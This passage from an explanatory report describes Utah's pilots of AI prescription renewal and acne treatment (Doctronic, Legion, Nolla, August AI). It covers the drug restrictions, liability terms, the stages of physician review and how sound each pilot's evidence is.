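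The office was more cautious about individual drugs. It called for removing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can cause dangerous ones. It proposed that patients taking apixaban or two similar drugs answer questions about bleeding before every refill, get a first supply of only 30 days, and see a physician at about 90 days. It also wanted to bar the AI from renewing short courses of steroids. The office has since confirmed that Doctronic's list no longer includes flecainide or butalbital, an ingredient in some headache tablets.

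The memorandum also dealt with liability. Doctronic's public terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting the pilot's renewals from the cap. A hospital buying a care-coordination tool should check the vendor's terms for similar clauses.

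An outside security test found that the system may be vulnerable to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the pilot's safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users.

### The pilots in late 2026

Doctronic's original 12 months ended in late October 2026. The agreement allows a single extension of up to a year, but according to the office's more recent account, the law allows up to two. Either way, the office has to decide whether to grant an extension. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme, but did not mention an extension or a move to phase two. The latest clear account of the phase is Fierce Healthcare's, which put the pilot in phase one after seven months.

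On 5 October, Nolla Health began using AI in Utah to start patients on acne treatment, which Doctronic's and Legion's systems are not allowed to do. Patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history, and the software grades the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot covers adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes people who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems.

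| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing about 190 common drugs | Renewing psychiatric maintenance drugs | Starting topical acne treatment |
| Reviewed before issue | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group, as revised | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Reviewed afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, under the signed agreement | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, weekly |
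| Later checks | 5–10% each month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% each month |

Nolla's final stage comes close to the full autonomy that PHTI called hypothetical in February, because the software would begin treatment and a physician would review only a sample of its decisions. The smaller numbers are defensible because the most likely harms are redness and peeling. But if reviewers find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Reviewers would be looking for rare errors, such as treating a patient who should have been excluded or mistaking another skin condition for acne, and a pilot of 100 people may not include any such patients.

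Utah handled Nolla's approval better than Doctronic's. Nolla met with the medical board before receiving permission, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. This partly solves the problem of a company evaluating its own work. Nolla must also report harmful events to the state within 24 hours.

August AI has approval for a pilot that refills medicines for people with long-term conditions. HealthDay reports that August AI needs regulators' written permission before it reduces human oversight, so completing a set number of cases will not be enough.

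*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the programme. Cybernews describes theirs as future pilots. People from both institutions already advise the state on healthcare AI, but advising doesn't require a hospital to accept the risk of using a tool on its own patients. Their pilots could produce better evidence than Doctronic's has so far, because both systems hold their patients' medical records, employ physicians who don't work for an AI vendor, and can see when a patient returns to hospital after a renewal.
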